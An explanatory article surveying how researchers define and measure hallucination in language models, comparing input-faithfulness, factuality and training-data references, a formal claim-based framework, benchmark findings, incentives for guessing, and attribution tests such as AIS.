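# Hallucination relative to a document, question, instruction or conversation

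## How hallucination came to be defined against the input

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Researchers say that a model hallucinates when it states something, usually fluently, without an adequate basis, but they disagree about what counts as a basis. The earliest definitions compare the output with the model's input, such as a sentence to translate or an article to summarise. Many later definitions compare it with facts about the world, and a few recent ones with the model's training data. The same sentence is often a hallucination under one definition but not another, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

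*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it was used favourably for a program filling in the detail missing from a blurred or damaged picture. In text generation, it took on the negative meaning it has in psychology, a perception with no stimulus behind it. Ji and colleagues draw the analogy that hallucinated text appears to rest on some real context that is hard to find.

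### Writing in response to an input

A model that receives an article and writes a summary of it is doing conditional generation, which means producing text in response to a given input. Let *x* stand for that input, the condition, and *y* for the output. The output consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, give the standard formula for the probability of a whole output:

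$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of output tokens before it, and *T* is the length of the output. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the condition and the output so far. A selection procedure chooses one, the program appends it to the output, and the process repeats.

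Suppose an article reports that an Ebola vaccine won approval in 2019, and the summary so far reads "The vaccine won approval in". A good model will put most of its probability on "2019", but some will remain on "2021". If the selection procedure chooses "2021", the model continues as though that date were right.

Every factor in the product depends on *x*, but the formula does not require *x* to support *y*. A probable continuation is usually supported by the input, but it need not be. The usual training does not ensure support either. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, point out that most summarisation systems learn by maximising the probability of a human-written summary, word by word, which does not necessarily reward them for staying faithful to the document. If the human summaries contain details that the documents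 lack, the training rewards the model for adding such details.

The condition covers everything the model receives before it starts to write. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, divide it into an optional history, a source of knowledge and an instruction. In practice it may contain any of these, alone or together:

- A document, for example a news report that forecasters expect six to nine hurricanes. (A model that CH-Wang and colleagues tested turned this into "six to 11".)
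- A question, such as "When was the latest Summer Olympics?", with no text attached from which to answer it.
- An instruction. The string "TL;DR:" after an article is enough to make many models summarise it.
- A conversation so far, in which, say, one speaker has just asked how to get a "turkey" in bowling and the model has to reply.

### Translations unrelated to the source sentence

Early work on hallucination in text concerned machine translation, where the input is the sentence to be translated. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, usually cited as Lee et al., Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) applied the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) give an example in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. The German source sentence says that one can detect something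 only if inspections are more rigorous, but the English output begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and goes on to call fighting a privilege.

Agarwal and colleagues found such cases by disturbing the input. Raunak and colleagues describe a version of this procedure in which a program translates a sentence and keeps the sentence for testing only if the result overlaps at least slightly with a human translation (a score above 0.09 on an adjusted form of BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap). The program then inserts one common word at the start of the source sentence and translates again. The case counts as a hallucination if the overlap between the two machine translations falls below 0.01, meaning that the added word changed almost the whole output.

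This narrow definition covers translations that are completely unrelated to their source, but not fluent translations with one invented detail. Raunak and colleagues place hallucination at the far end of a range of translation faults and list mistranslated names as a different fault. They also add "natural" hallucinations, which occur without any disturbance of the input and are either fluent sentences unrelated to the source or strings of repeating phrases. Both forms are judged by the whole output, and a quick look at the source is usually enough to identify them.

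### The summarisation study of 2020

Summarization needed a finer definition, because a summary can follow its article closely and still contain a few words that the article does not support. Maynez and colleagues called a summary hallucinated if any span of its words is not supported by the input document. A summary may paraphrase the document or include anything a reader could infer from it. The definition does not depend on truth, so a correct detail that is neither stated in the document nor inferable from it is still a hallucination, which they called a factual hallucination.

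Maynez and colleagues also split hallucinations by where the material comes from. Their running example is an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, which mentions Sadiq Khan as a likely rival. One system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". They call this an intrinsic hallucination because the name and the office both occur in the article, but the system combined them into something the article does not say. Another system renamed the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic hallucination because no Nigel appears in the article. The year "2016", which one system supplied for the election, is also an extrinsic hallucination, even though it is correct and appears in the journalist's own summary.

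The study used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the test portion and gathered five summaries of each, one by the journalist and one from each of four systems. PTGen was a recurrent network that could copy words from the article, and TConvS2S was a convolutional network. Trans2S and BERTS2S had the same transformer design, but BERTS2S started from the weights of BERT, a model already trained on a large body of general text. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs, marked the unsupported spans and labelled each one intrinsic or extrinsic.

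In a second round, three annotators judged whether 1,869 hallucinated machine-written summaries were true, and could consult Wikipedia and Google Search. The journalists' sentences were excluded because they were presumed to be factual. All figures below are percentages, and the last column is the fourth figure divided by the second.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type | Extrinsic and factual | Factual share of extrinsic |
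|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Trans2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| BERTS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | – | – |

Roughly three quarters of the machine summaries contained a hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and only about 6 percent of those, across the four systems, were factually right. The pretrained system, BERTS2S, did best on both measures. These systems are long obsolete, and their rates can't be used to judge current models, but the method of marking spans against a document and then judging truth separately has lasted.

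By this definition, professional reporters "hallucinated" in 76.9 percent of their summaries, more often than two of the four systems. This happened because XSum uses each article's introductory sentence as its summary, and that sentence often contains a name or date that the rest of the article never repeats. Training on such pairs encouraged systems to add material of their own, and unlike the reporters, they mostly added false information.

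Two features of the count lower the factual share. A summary counted as factual only if all three annotators said so, and they judged each summary as a whole, so a correct addition did not count if it appeared next to a wrong one. The summary with the correct "2016", for example, also contained a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) returned to XSum with a newer system, BART, and judged single entities (names, places, dates and numbers). Of 2,838 entities in 800 summaries, 862 were extrinsic hallucinations, and 441 of those, about half, were true. A typical one is the title "European Commission President" for a man whom the article calls only Mr Juncker. The increase from 6 percent to about half reflects both a better model and a smaller unit of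 judgment, and the two studies do not show how much each contributed.

Neither group thought that every hallucination was a fault. Maynez and colleagues accepted additions that are factual and improve the summary, and they noted that the field had no consensus on this. Cao and colleagues went further and argued that true additions can help a reader understand the summary. Both papers use "hallucination" to describe a relation between a summary and a document, without implying that the summary is wrong.

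### The survey and its vocabulary

Ji and colleagues gathered the work on summarisation, translation, dialogue, question answering and the description of data tables, and defined hallucination across all of it as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Their definitions of the two types became the common ones. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is output that the source can neither support nor contradict.

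The survey's definition is close to that of Maynez and colleagues but not identical. The article on the mayoral race does not confirm that Khan was a former mayor. If it does not rule this out either, the claim is intrinsic under the older wording but extrinsic under the survey's. Later usage tends to apply "intrinsic" both to claims that contradict the source and to claims that garble it.

It helps to separate how a claim relates to the reference from what that relation is called. The reference is the information used to check a reply, and a claim is a single statement in the reply that this check can find true, false or undecided. A supported claim follows from the reference, a contradicted claim conflicts with it, and an absent claim does neither. CH-Wang and colleagues illustrate all three with a passage in which a man named Deckard can now buy his wife, whose name is Iran, a Nubian goat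 in Los Angeles. "Deckard can now purchase an animal for his wife" is supported. "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" misreads the passage and is an intrinsic hallucination. "A Nubian goat is a British domestic goat breed" is absent from the passage and therefore extrinsic, although CH-Wang and colleagues treat it as correct.

The goat sentence also shows the difference between faithfulness and factuality. Faithfulness means agreement with the condition, whether or not the condition is true, while factuality means agreement with the facts. A summary that repeats an article's mistake is faithful but not factual. Some papers from the period erased this distinction by using "factual" to mean "in agreement with the source document", but Ji and colleagues agreed with Maynez and colleagues that the two should be kept separate.

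The meaning of "source" in the survey, however, already varied by task. In summarisation it is the article, and in table description it is the table. In dialogue it is the conversation so far, some supplied background text, or both, and researchers tolerated more invention there because a chat partner should also be engaging. For question answering, the source became world knowledge. In one of the survey's examples, the user asks about the Dow Jones Industrial Average without supplying any document, and the answer describes an index of 30 stock indexes. Ji and colleagues count this as an intrinsic hallucination because, according to Wikipedia, the index covers 30 companies.

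### From unfaithful to untrue

As models grew able to answer from what they had absorbed in training, researchers usually came to judge hallucination against facts about the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, observe that many current papers use the word to mean fluent content that is factually wrong. They give an example where the older and newer uses conflict. A prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher working on open questions might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by stating in advance what the output is judged against and which source takes priority when sources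 conflict.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the wide sense, in which hallucinations are plausible falsehoods. They asked a model to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. No document in the prompt contradicts any of those dates. A definition tied to a supplied text can't distinguish them from the right date, which would also be absent from the text. This is a fair argument for widening the term.

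As a result, the term no longer has an agreed meaning. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 review that searched fourteen bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage, and another review of 103 publications on language processing that reached a similar result. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues want to restrict the word to such errors, meaning incorrect answers given without any sign of doubt. Their definition excludes all correct answers, whereas for Maynez and colleagues a correct addition could be a hallucination.

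### Two meanings of "extrinsic"

The drift has also given one of the technical terms two meanings. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) objected to the widening of the term "hallucination" and wanted to keep it separate from factual error. Three of them had worked on the 2022 survey, and the new paper kept the survey's two labels but redefined them. It defines intrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the input and extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data.

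The passage about Deckard neither supports nor contradicts the sentence about the Nubian goat, so the sentence is extrinsic in the survey's sense. It is not extrinsic in Bang and colleagues' sense if the training data contain the same fact about the breed. Agnimo and colleagues, who follow the newer usage, count any statement that the supplied context fails to support as intrinsic, even a true one, so by their rule the goat sentence is intrinsic. Kalai and colleagues use another definition, in which extrinsic hallucinations contradict "the training data or external reality".

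Under the newer meaning, some false answers are also not hallucinations. Bang and colleagues imagine a model with training data up to September 2023 that is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names the Tokyo games of 2021. The answer is out of date, since Paris had hosted the games by then, but it agrees with what the model learned, so they do not count it as a hallucination of either type. They do count a confident description of a bookstore that never existed. Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have been trained on it.

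## What a verdict of hallucination depends on

Whether the Sherlock Holmes reply is a hallucination depends on what the judge compares it with. Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination involves such a choice, though most papers leave it unstated. Their framework breaks the choice into parts, so two people who disagree about a reply can find out whether they are applying different tests.

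### The definition

Five things go into a verdict. The evaluator, meaning whoever designs the test or judges the reply, has to settle all of them.

- The reference world, *W*, fixes what is true for the purposes of the test. It may be a document, a database, a simulator or a dated copy of Wikipedia. Formally, it consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules for which states can occur with which histories.
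- The view, *V*, is the part of that world the model can see when it receives the input *x*.
- The conflict rule, *P*, determines which source wins when two disagree. For example, a retrieved document may override what the model absorbed in training.
- The claims, *C*(*y*), are the separate checkable statements in the reply *y*.
- The truth function, $T_{W,P}(x,c)$, gives each claim *c* one of three values: true, false or unknown.

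The definition is then:

$$y \text{ hallucinates with respect to } (W,P) \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

A reply counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the reference and the conflict rule. A long reply with one false claim therefore gets the same verdict as one that is entirely invented. Unknown claims and omissions do not count.

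The evaluator also decides how to divide the reply into claims. Liu and colleagues warn against turning "X is likely true" into "X is true". They exclude vague hedges from the definition because nothing could show them to be false, but they treat "X is 70% likely to be true" as a claim in its own right.

The view affects the verdict only by determining which sources the conflict rule reconciles, and it does not appear in the formula. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature without supplying a document, and the model names Haruki Murakami. The view is empty, but the claim is still false because Jon Fosse won.

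The text available to a model is more useful for explaining errors. Retrieval-augmented generation adds to that text by searching for passages and placing them in the prompt. This could fix the Nobel answer, but it would not help a model that misreads the passage in its prompt.

The framework also covers actions. In another example, a user tells a model that operates web pages to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, but the model tries to click "Submit". Liu and colleagues treat the click as a false claim that such a button exists. If the model had read the page correctly but chosen a poor action, they would call it a planning error.

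### The museum notice

Suppose a museum notice gives an opening time of 10, closure on Mondays and a price of 8 euros. A visitor asks a chatbot about the museum, and it replies that the museum opens at 10, shuts at 6 and charges 12 euros. The notice supports the opening time, doesn't give a closing time and contradicts the price.

Suppose the museum also has a website, which gives a closing time of 6 and a price of 12 euros but no opening time. The evaluator can use the notice, the website or both as the reference. Using only one source means deciding how to treat claims it does not cover, and using both means deciding which price to accept.

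| Reference | Rule | Opens at 10 | Shuts at 6 | Charges 12 euros | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Absent claims are unknown | True | Unknown | False | Yes |
| Notice | Absent claims are false | True | False | False | Yes |
| Website | Absent claims are unknown | Unknown | True | True | No |
| Website | Absent claims are false | False | True | True | Yes |
| Both | Notice wins | True | True | False | Yes |
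| Both | Website wins | True | True | True | No |

The reply is the same in all six rows, but no claim keeps the same value in all of them. Even the opening time, which is correct according to the notice, leads to a verdict of hallucination in the fourth row. The first two rows have the same overall verdict, but the share of false claims rises from one third to two thirds. The hallucination rate would therefore change between those rows if it were counted per claim, but not if it were counted per reply.

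The missing Monday closure does not affect the verdict in any row. A visitor who arrives on a Monday will find the doors locked, but the chatbot made no false claim about Mondays. An evaluator who cares about omissions needs a separate test for them.

The table also does not record what the chatbot could see. If it had only the notice and the evaluator checked its answer against the website, an answer of "12 euros" would pass, although it was a lucky guess. An answer of "8 euros", copied accurately from the notice, would be a hallucination under the definition.

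### Claims the source does not cover

Liu and colleagues present their definition as one that includes the earlier ones, but the summarisation study of 2020 is hard to fit under it. That study counted every unsupported span as a hallucination, including spans that the article did not contradict. Under the newer definition, a reply is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that the truth function marks false. The function marks a claim false if the source contradicts it, but may not if the claim is only absent from the source.

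The two definitions agree on every possible reply only if the truth function returns "false" for every absent claim. For example, a reply's only claim might be that the museum shuts at 6, which is absent from the notice. This reply is a hallucination under the summarisation definition, but under the newer one it is a hallucination only if the truth function returns "false" for that claim. The same is true of any other absent claim. If the function returns "false" for all of them, both definitions count the same replies as hallucinations.

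An evaluator can get this result by declaring the source complete, so that anything it omits counts as false. Logicians call this a closed-world assumption. Liu and colleagues make it in their summarisation example about a company's quarterly earnings. One rule of their reference world is that the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events".

Liu and colleagues do not declare the document complete in their retrieval example. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. The claim about the capital is false, but Liu and colleagues mark the population claim as unknown because the document gives no figure. If they had declared the document complete, as they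 did with the earnings article, the population claim would have been false too.

Both settings are legitimate, but the assumption that the source is complete is easy to overlook because it belongs to the rules of the reference world and not to the conflict rule. The assumption is also strange if taken literally. If the notice were complete, it would be false that the museum shuts at 6, at 5 or at any other hour, so the museum would never shut. Ordinary closed-world reasoning would also make "the museum does not shut at 6" true, but an annotator in the summarisation study would have marked it as unsupported, since nobody could infer it from the notice. To reproduce the older definition exactly, the evaluator has to mark both "the museum shuts at 6" and its denial as false. The framework therefore does include the older definition, but only by using "false" to mean "not supported by the source".

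The choice can change a hallucination rate severalfold. For the best system in the summarisation study, the rate for hallucinations of either type was more than four times the rate for intrinsic ones alone, though the intrinsic rate only roughly indicates how many summaries contradicted their article.

Other authors disagree about claims absent from the reference even when the reference is not a document. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) uses the training data as its reference and counts a statement as a hallucination if no training example supports it, even if the statement is correct, on the grounds that the model had no proper basis for it. If a claim cannot be evaluated, Liu and colleagues want the evaluator to mark it as unknown or ambiguous. Bang and colleagues' definitions could cause some confusion, because intrinsic hallucination includes content that the input does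 not support, while extrinsic hallucination covers content that the input neither supports nor refutes. The museum's closing time fits both definitions if the training data do not support it either.

The case for treating absent claims as false is strongest for summaries. Readers assume that everything in a summary comes from the article, so an addition misleads them about the article even when it is true. The case is much weaker for open questions, because no reference covers the whole world. For these, Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded and dated reference, such as a particular copy of Wikipedia, and accept that the test then measures agreement with that reference rather than absolute truth. Treating the copy as complete would make every true claim missing from it count as a hallucination.

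### Simulated worlds

A reference can be literally complete if the evaluator builds the world. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) does this with gridworlds, chess positions and the file system of a Linux computer. A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves among objects and doors. A program tracks the full state of each world, so it can produce the correct answers without human annotators. The benchmark has 839 questions about gridworlds, 350 about chess and 529 about the Linux tasks.

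These worlds let the researchers change one part of the framework at a time. They varied the view by presenting the same board as a list of objects or as a drawing made of text characters. GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, answered 18.8 percent of questions wrongly with the list and 39.5 percent with the drawing. For GPT-5.5, the best performer, the figures were 1.1 and 3.1 percent. Some levels also contained notice-boards that contradicted what the agent had seen. Under the conflict rule for these levels, the agent should trust its own observations, but models consistently relied on the notice-boards instead.

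The benchmark departs from the formal definition on questions about things the agent has not observed, such as the contents of an unvisited room. The simulator specifies what is in the room, so by the formula a definite answer is either true or false, and a lucky guess should pass. *HalluWorld* instead tests whether the model recognises that it cannot determine the answer, and treats a definite answer without enough evidence as a failure. The verdict on these questions therefore depends on the view, which the formula leaves out.

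Judging answers against a complete world also stretches the term "hallucination" to cover mistakes that many people would call failures of reasoning. GPT-5.5 got only 0.4 percent of the gridworld questions about what was directly visible wrong, but it got 25.3 percent wrong when the questions were about cause and effect, such as what a fire, flood or pressure plate would do next. The benchmark reports both figures as hallucination rates, although Liu and colleagues write in the framework paper that they do not call every wrong answer a hallucination.

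### Two taxonomies in the same terms

Most surveys sort hallucinations into types instead of listing the choices behind a verdict. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses two types. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified, and faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's input or from the rest of the reply. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, in circulation since 2023) uses three types: input-conflicting, context-conflicting and fact-conflicting. According to *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), Huang and colleagues formed their faithfulness type by merging the input-conflicting and context-conflicting types and adding logical inconsistency.

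Huang and colleagues give an example of each of their types:

- **Factual contradiction:** a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone.
- **Factual fabrication:** a model describes how the building of the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence.
- **Instruction inconsistency:** a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers, in English, that it is Paris.
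- **Context inconsistency:** a summary places the source of the Nile in mountain ranges, where the supplied passage has the Great Lakes region.
- **Logical inconsistency:** a model correctly reduces an equation to 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3.

Most of the types correspond to a choice of reference, as the table shows.

| Taxonomy | Type | Reference | Fits the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
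| Huang and colleagues | Factual contradiction | Facts of the world | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Factual fabrication | Facts of the world | Only if absent claims are false |
| Huang and colleagues | Instruction inconsistency | The instruction | Only with an implied claim |
| Huang and colleagues | Context inconsistency | The supplied text | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Logical inconsistency | The reply's earlier steps and the rules of logic | Yes |
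| Zhang and colleagues | Input-conflicting | The supplied text and the instruction | Yes for the text, doubtful for the instruction |
| Zhang and colleagues | Context-conflicting | What the model has already written | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fact-conflicting | Facts of the world | Yes |

The two surveys use "context" differently. Huang and colleagues mean the text supplied to the model, such as the passage about the Nile, while Zhang and colleagues mean the model's own earlier output. *Drowzee* (2024), a paper on testing models for factual errors, gives the example of a model that starts talking about one person and later confuses them with another.

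Instruction inconsistency fits the framework worst. If a user asks for a translation and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", the reply states nothing false. An evaluator could argue that it falsely implies that this is the requested translation. Liu and colleagues do infer a claim from the click on the missing button, but they treat ignoring an instruction as a separate kind of error, in which the model has the facts right but disregards the goal. The two surveys therefore count as hallucinations some replies that the framework would classify differently.

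Some misunderstandings cannot be detected under any of the three schemes. Kalai and colleagues describe a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nothing in the prompt or the reply shows the mistake, so to detect it the evaluator would need to know what the user had in mind.

Neither taxonomy has a rule for cases where the references conflict. Suppose the museum's website gives the current price, 12 euros, and the supplied notice gives an outdated price of 8 euros. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, a reply of 12 euros is a faithfulness hallucination because it contradicts the notice, and a reply of 8 euros is a factuality hallucination because it contradicts the facts. The chatbot can avoid both labels only by reporting the disagreement or declining to answer. The types are useful for describing what went wrong, but an evaluator who needs a single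 verdict still has to decide which reference has priority.

Bang and colleagues object that both taxonomies mix hallucination with factuality, because each includes a class of conflicts with world knowledge. Judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. They think hallucination should be judged only against the model's training data and input. They add that the two problems have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when uncertain will hallucinate less without knowing any more, while retrieval can supply facts it lacks.

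In the framework's terms, Bang and colleagues replace the facts of the world with the training data as the reference. This addresses a gap in the older schemes, neither of which has a type for conflict with training data. The charge of mixing is less convincing against Huang and colleagues, who keep factuality and faithfulness apart, although they call both hallucination. One drawback of the replacement is that Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a false claim that the model picked up from one unreliable web page would not count.

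Researchers have not agreed on how to classify hallucinations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the number of overlapping taxonomies as a sign that researchers are still working out the categories. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still divides hallucinations into those of factuality and those of faithfulness.

### Hallucination as guessing

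Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, focus more on why a model produces a falsehood when it could answer "I don't know". They avoid the problem of definition by starting from an abstract set of errors. For hallucination, the set contains every plausible reply with one or more falsehoods, while "I don't know" counts as a valid reply. One false claim is enough, as in Liu and colleagues' definition.

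The first part of their explanation concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the data is true. This result holds for models whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the data, as pretraining encourages. The same minimum applies if hallucination means a statement that is not grounded in the training data, because a false statement cannot be grounded in data that contain no errors.

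The second part concerns grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in the 2025 version of the paper, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

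They propose to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. With a confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Guessing then beats abstaining only when its expected score is above zero:

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0 \iff p>t$$

Suppose a visitor asks when the museum shuts, the chatbot has only the notice, and its best guess of 6 has a 40 percent chance of being right. Under ordinary grading, the guess earns 0.4 points on average. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the guess averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points and the chatbot scores better by abstaining.

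Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to test the effect of the grading. They had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it also lowered the share of correct answers, which for Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71 to 61 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. In another run, the prompt offered half credit for abstaining, which makes guessing worthwhile only when the model is more than 50 percent confident. A one-point penalty for errors sets the same threshold. On the scale with that penalty, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

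Liu and colleagues agree that models should be able to abstain, but reply that abstaining does not correct a wrong picture of the world. They imagine a web agent that is unaware of an existing Submit button. If the agent judges its own uncertainty well, it will report that it does not know how to finish the task, which avoids hallucination but still leaves the task undone.

This is a sound point about usefulness, but it does not show that Kalai and colleagues are wrong about hallucination, since neither group would say that an agent that abstains has hallucinated. They disagree about bluffing. Liu and colleagues reserve the term "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world, and put confident answers produced under bad incentives in a separate category. But Liu and colleagues' formula cannot make that distinction, because it uses only the claims in the reply. An invented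 birthday is false whether or not the model was bluffing, so the formula counts it as a hallucination either way.

Guessing does not explain every falsehood. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which models repeat common human misconceptions, as evidence that a wrong answer need not be a random guess. Kalai and colleagues accept that models also copy errors from their training data. A model that is confident of a misconception is unlikely to abstain, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. It may also give the same wrong answer every time, so asking it twice would not expose the error.

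## A document as the condition

When a user supplies a document and asks for a summary or an answer drawn from it, the document is the natural reference for checking the reply. The checker, who may be a person or a program, still has to decide what each sentence claims, how far to reason from the document's words, how much outside knowledge to use, and whether one unsupported claim fails the whole reply. Researchers have made these decisions differently, and the hallucination rates they report differ partly for that reason.

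### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) introduced a widely used test, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The checker puts "according to the source" in front of a sentence and asks whether the result is right. Suppose the source is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The sentence "Harrison was 25 when the album came out" passes because it follows from those dates.

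The formal version uses a sentence *s*, a time *t* at which someone reads it, and the passages *P* that the system gives as its source. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The time matters for sentences such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". Harrison died in November 2001, so a paragraph with that date supports the sentence for a reader in 2021 but not for one in 2010.

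AIS measures faithfulness, not factuality. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, because they wanted to assess that in a separate task. The test has only two outcomes, so a claim that is absent from the source fails just as a contradicted one does. In one of their examples, the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, and the reply gives "late 1904". The reply fails because nothing in the source supports "late", even though the subway did open in October of that year.

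### Making the sentence stand alone

Many sentences need added context before the test can be applied to them. Suppose a user asks how old Harrison was when the album came out, and the model replies "He was 25 years old". The checker needs to know who "he" is. Adding the name is not enough, because "George Harrison was 25 years old" was true for only one year of his life. The checker has to fill in the missing context from the conversation and test the full claim, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. This rewritten sentence, which linguists call an explicature, has the same meaning as the original but makes sense without the earlier conversation.

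The checker must not use the source to do the rewriting. In Rashkin and colleagues' procedure, annotators first see only the reply and any earlier turns of the conversation, and decide whether they can understand it. They see the source only if they can. Annotators who saw the source from the start could fill gaps in the reply without noticing. For example, a summary might begin "seismologists put the magnitude at 7.9" without naming an earthquake. An annotator who had read the article would know which earthquake this was, but someone reading only the summary would not.

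The AIS percentage excludes replies that fail the first stage, which can make a poor system look good. One small model not trained for the task scored 82.6 percent on a set of conversational questions, but annotators could understand only 43 percent of its replies. About 36 percent of all its replies passed both stages.

Names can make a reply hard to judge even when the sentence seems complete. One reply credited an award to Ann Veneman, but the retrieved passage had only "she" and "Veneman". Three of the five annotators failed the reply because they could not be sure the passage meant the same person. In similar cases, the annotators were often more lenient than two of the researchers, who rated a small sample.

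Even so, people can apply the test fairly consistently. Nine trained annotators judged summaries, table descriptions and two sets of conversations, with five judgments for each reply. Their agreement on attribution, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), ranged from 0.69 for news summaries to 0.79 for one of the conversation sets. The scores also fell, as they should, when the researchers hid the document from the model. On the conversational questions, trained models that could read the document scored 87 to 88 percent, compared with 22 to 25 percent for models that could not.

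### Paraphrase, arithmetic and inference

A reply seldom repeats the document word for word, so the checker has to decide how much reasoning to allow. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, distinguish two kinds of support. A sentence that the document implies has explicit support if the document also contains an equivalent for every event, relation and state in the sentence, and implicit support otherwise. In one of their articles, Eugene was awarded the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, as Osaka had been for 2007. If a summary adds "this is not the first time", that statement has implicit support.

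Arithmetic is usually acceptable, but it may depend on facts that the document lacks. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a reply that gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the reply, the checker also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions, which the source specifies only for the first.

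A paraphrase can depend on outside knowledge in the same way. One article used by Ding and colleagues reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. A model summarized this as Nicklaus winning the Masters tournament six times. Readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will see a paraphrase, while others will find no mention of six Masters titles in the passage. Ding and colleagues object that the "generic hearer" of AIS hides this difference between annotators. Rashkin and colleagues had acknowledged the problem and told annotators to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text.

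Ding and colleagues give such sentences a label of their own, Out-Dependent. Let *D* be the document, *E* the relevant knowledge of the world, and $\vDash$ the relation "logically implies". A sentence *s* is Out-Dependent if

$$D \nvDash s \quad\text{and}\quad (E \cup D) \vDash s$$

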